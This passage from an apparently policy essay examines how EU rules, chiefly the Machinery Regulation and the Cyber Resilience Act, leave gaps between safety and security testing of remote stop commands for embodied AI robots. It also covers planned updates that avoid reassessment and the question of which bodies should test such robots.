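The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a joint test of safety and security, because it requires machines' control systems to be safe and to withstand attacks. A careful assessor could test both at once by trying to stop a robot during a simulated attack. But the regulation doesn't clearly forbid an assessor from accepting a stopping test from one team and a security report from another.

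Suppose a delivery robot accepts stop commands only with a valid digital signature. The safety team sends 100 remote stop commands over a good connection, and the robot halts every time. The security team sends 100 forged commands, and the robot rejects them all. The robot passes both tests, but an attacker can still block the operator's genuine stop command by flooding the server that issues the signatures. Neither team tested this, because the safety team assumed a working server and the security team checked only whether unauthorized commands got through.

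Updates create a similar gap. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A manufacturer that plans regular updates may therefore send many of them without the new assessment that a substantial modification requires. The robot must still be safe, but a security update that slows its signature checks could delay braking by half a second. At five metres per second, the robot would travel another 2.5 metres before it began to brake.

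Liu considers the central risk of embodied AI to be "governance lag", where companies may deploy robots faster than public institutions can observe the effects and respond. He finds that many rules already exist but are split among separate legal, technical, labour, competition and social-protection regimes. The rules on remote stops are similarly split. In the EU, one robot may fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act, with AI requirements to follow in 2028. A manufacturer can reuse some of its evidence, but two separate test reports do not amount to a joint test.

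It is also unclear who would run such a test. Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect today's consumer-safety laboratories, which check things like materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate embodied AI. They ask whether these laboratories should take on the work or whether governments need new bodies with AI expertise. Testing a remote stop would require knowing how to attack a network and how to judge where a moving robot can safely stop.
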